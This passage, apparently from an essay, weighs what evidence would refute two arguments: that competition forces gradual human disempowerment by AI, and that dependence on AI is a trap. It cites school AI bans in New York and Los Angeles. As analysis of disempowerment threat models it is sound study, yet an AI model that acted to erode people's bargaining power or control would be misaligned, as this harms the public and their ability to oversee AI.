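Resistance would refute the argument for gradual disempowerment only if it beat competition in the long run. For example, several large countries might reserve their courts, police and senior government posts for people, and keep doing so for 20 years after AI could do the work better and more cheaply. If they weren't overtaken by more automated rivals or forced to give up the rule, the claim that competition compels replacement would be wrong. A population that lost most of its bargaining power and then won it back would be an even stronger refutation.

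Different evidence would refute the claim that technological autonomy is a trap. Countries on several continents would have to recognise serious harm from AI in an activity where they had come to depend on it, stop using it there, and restore a good service within a few years at an acceptable cost. That would show that societies can give up AI even after coming to depend on it. The school bans are only weak evidence of this, because most lessons worked without generative AI until a few years ago and many teachers remember how to teach without it.

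Resistance could also refute one account but not the other. If a government withdrew a harmful AI system on its own initiative, with no say from its citizens, it would have escaped the trap, but no one would have regained their influence.

The first useful evidence may come in 2027, when the bans in New York and Los Angeles expire. By then, software companies will have had a year to lobby against them, and parents will have seen how their children learn without AI for a year. An extension at that point would be better evidence of lasting resistance than the original bans.
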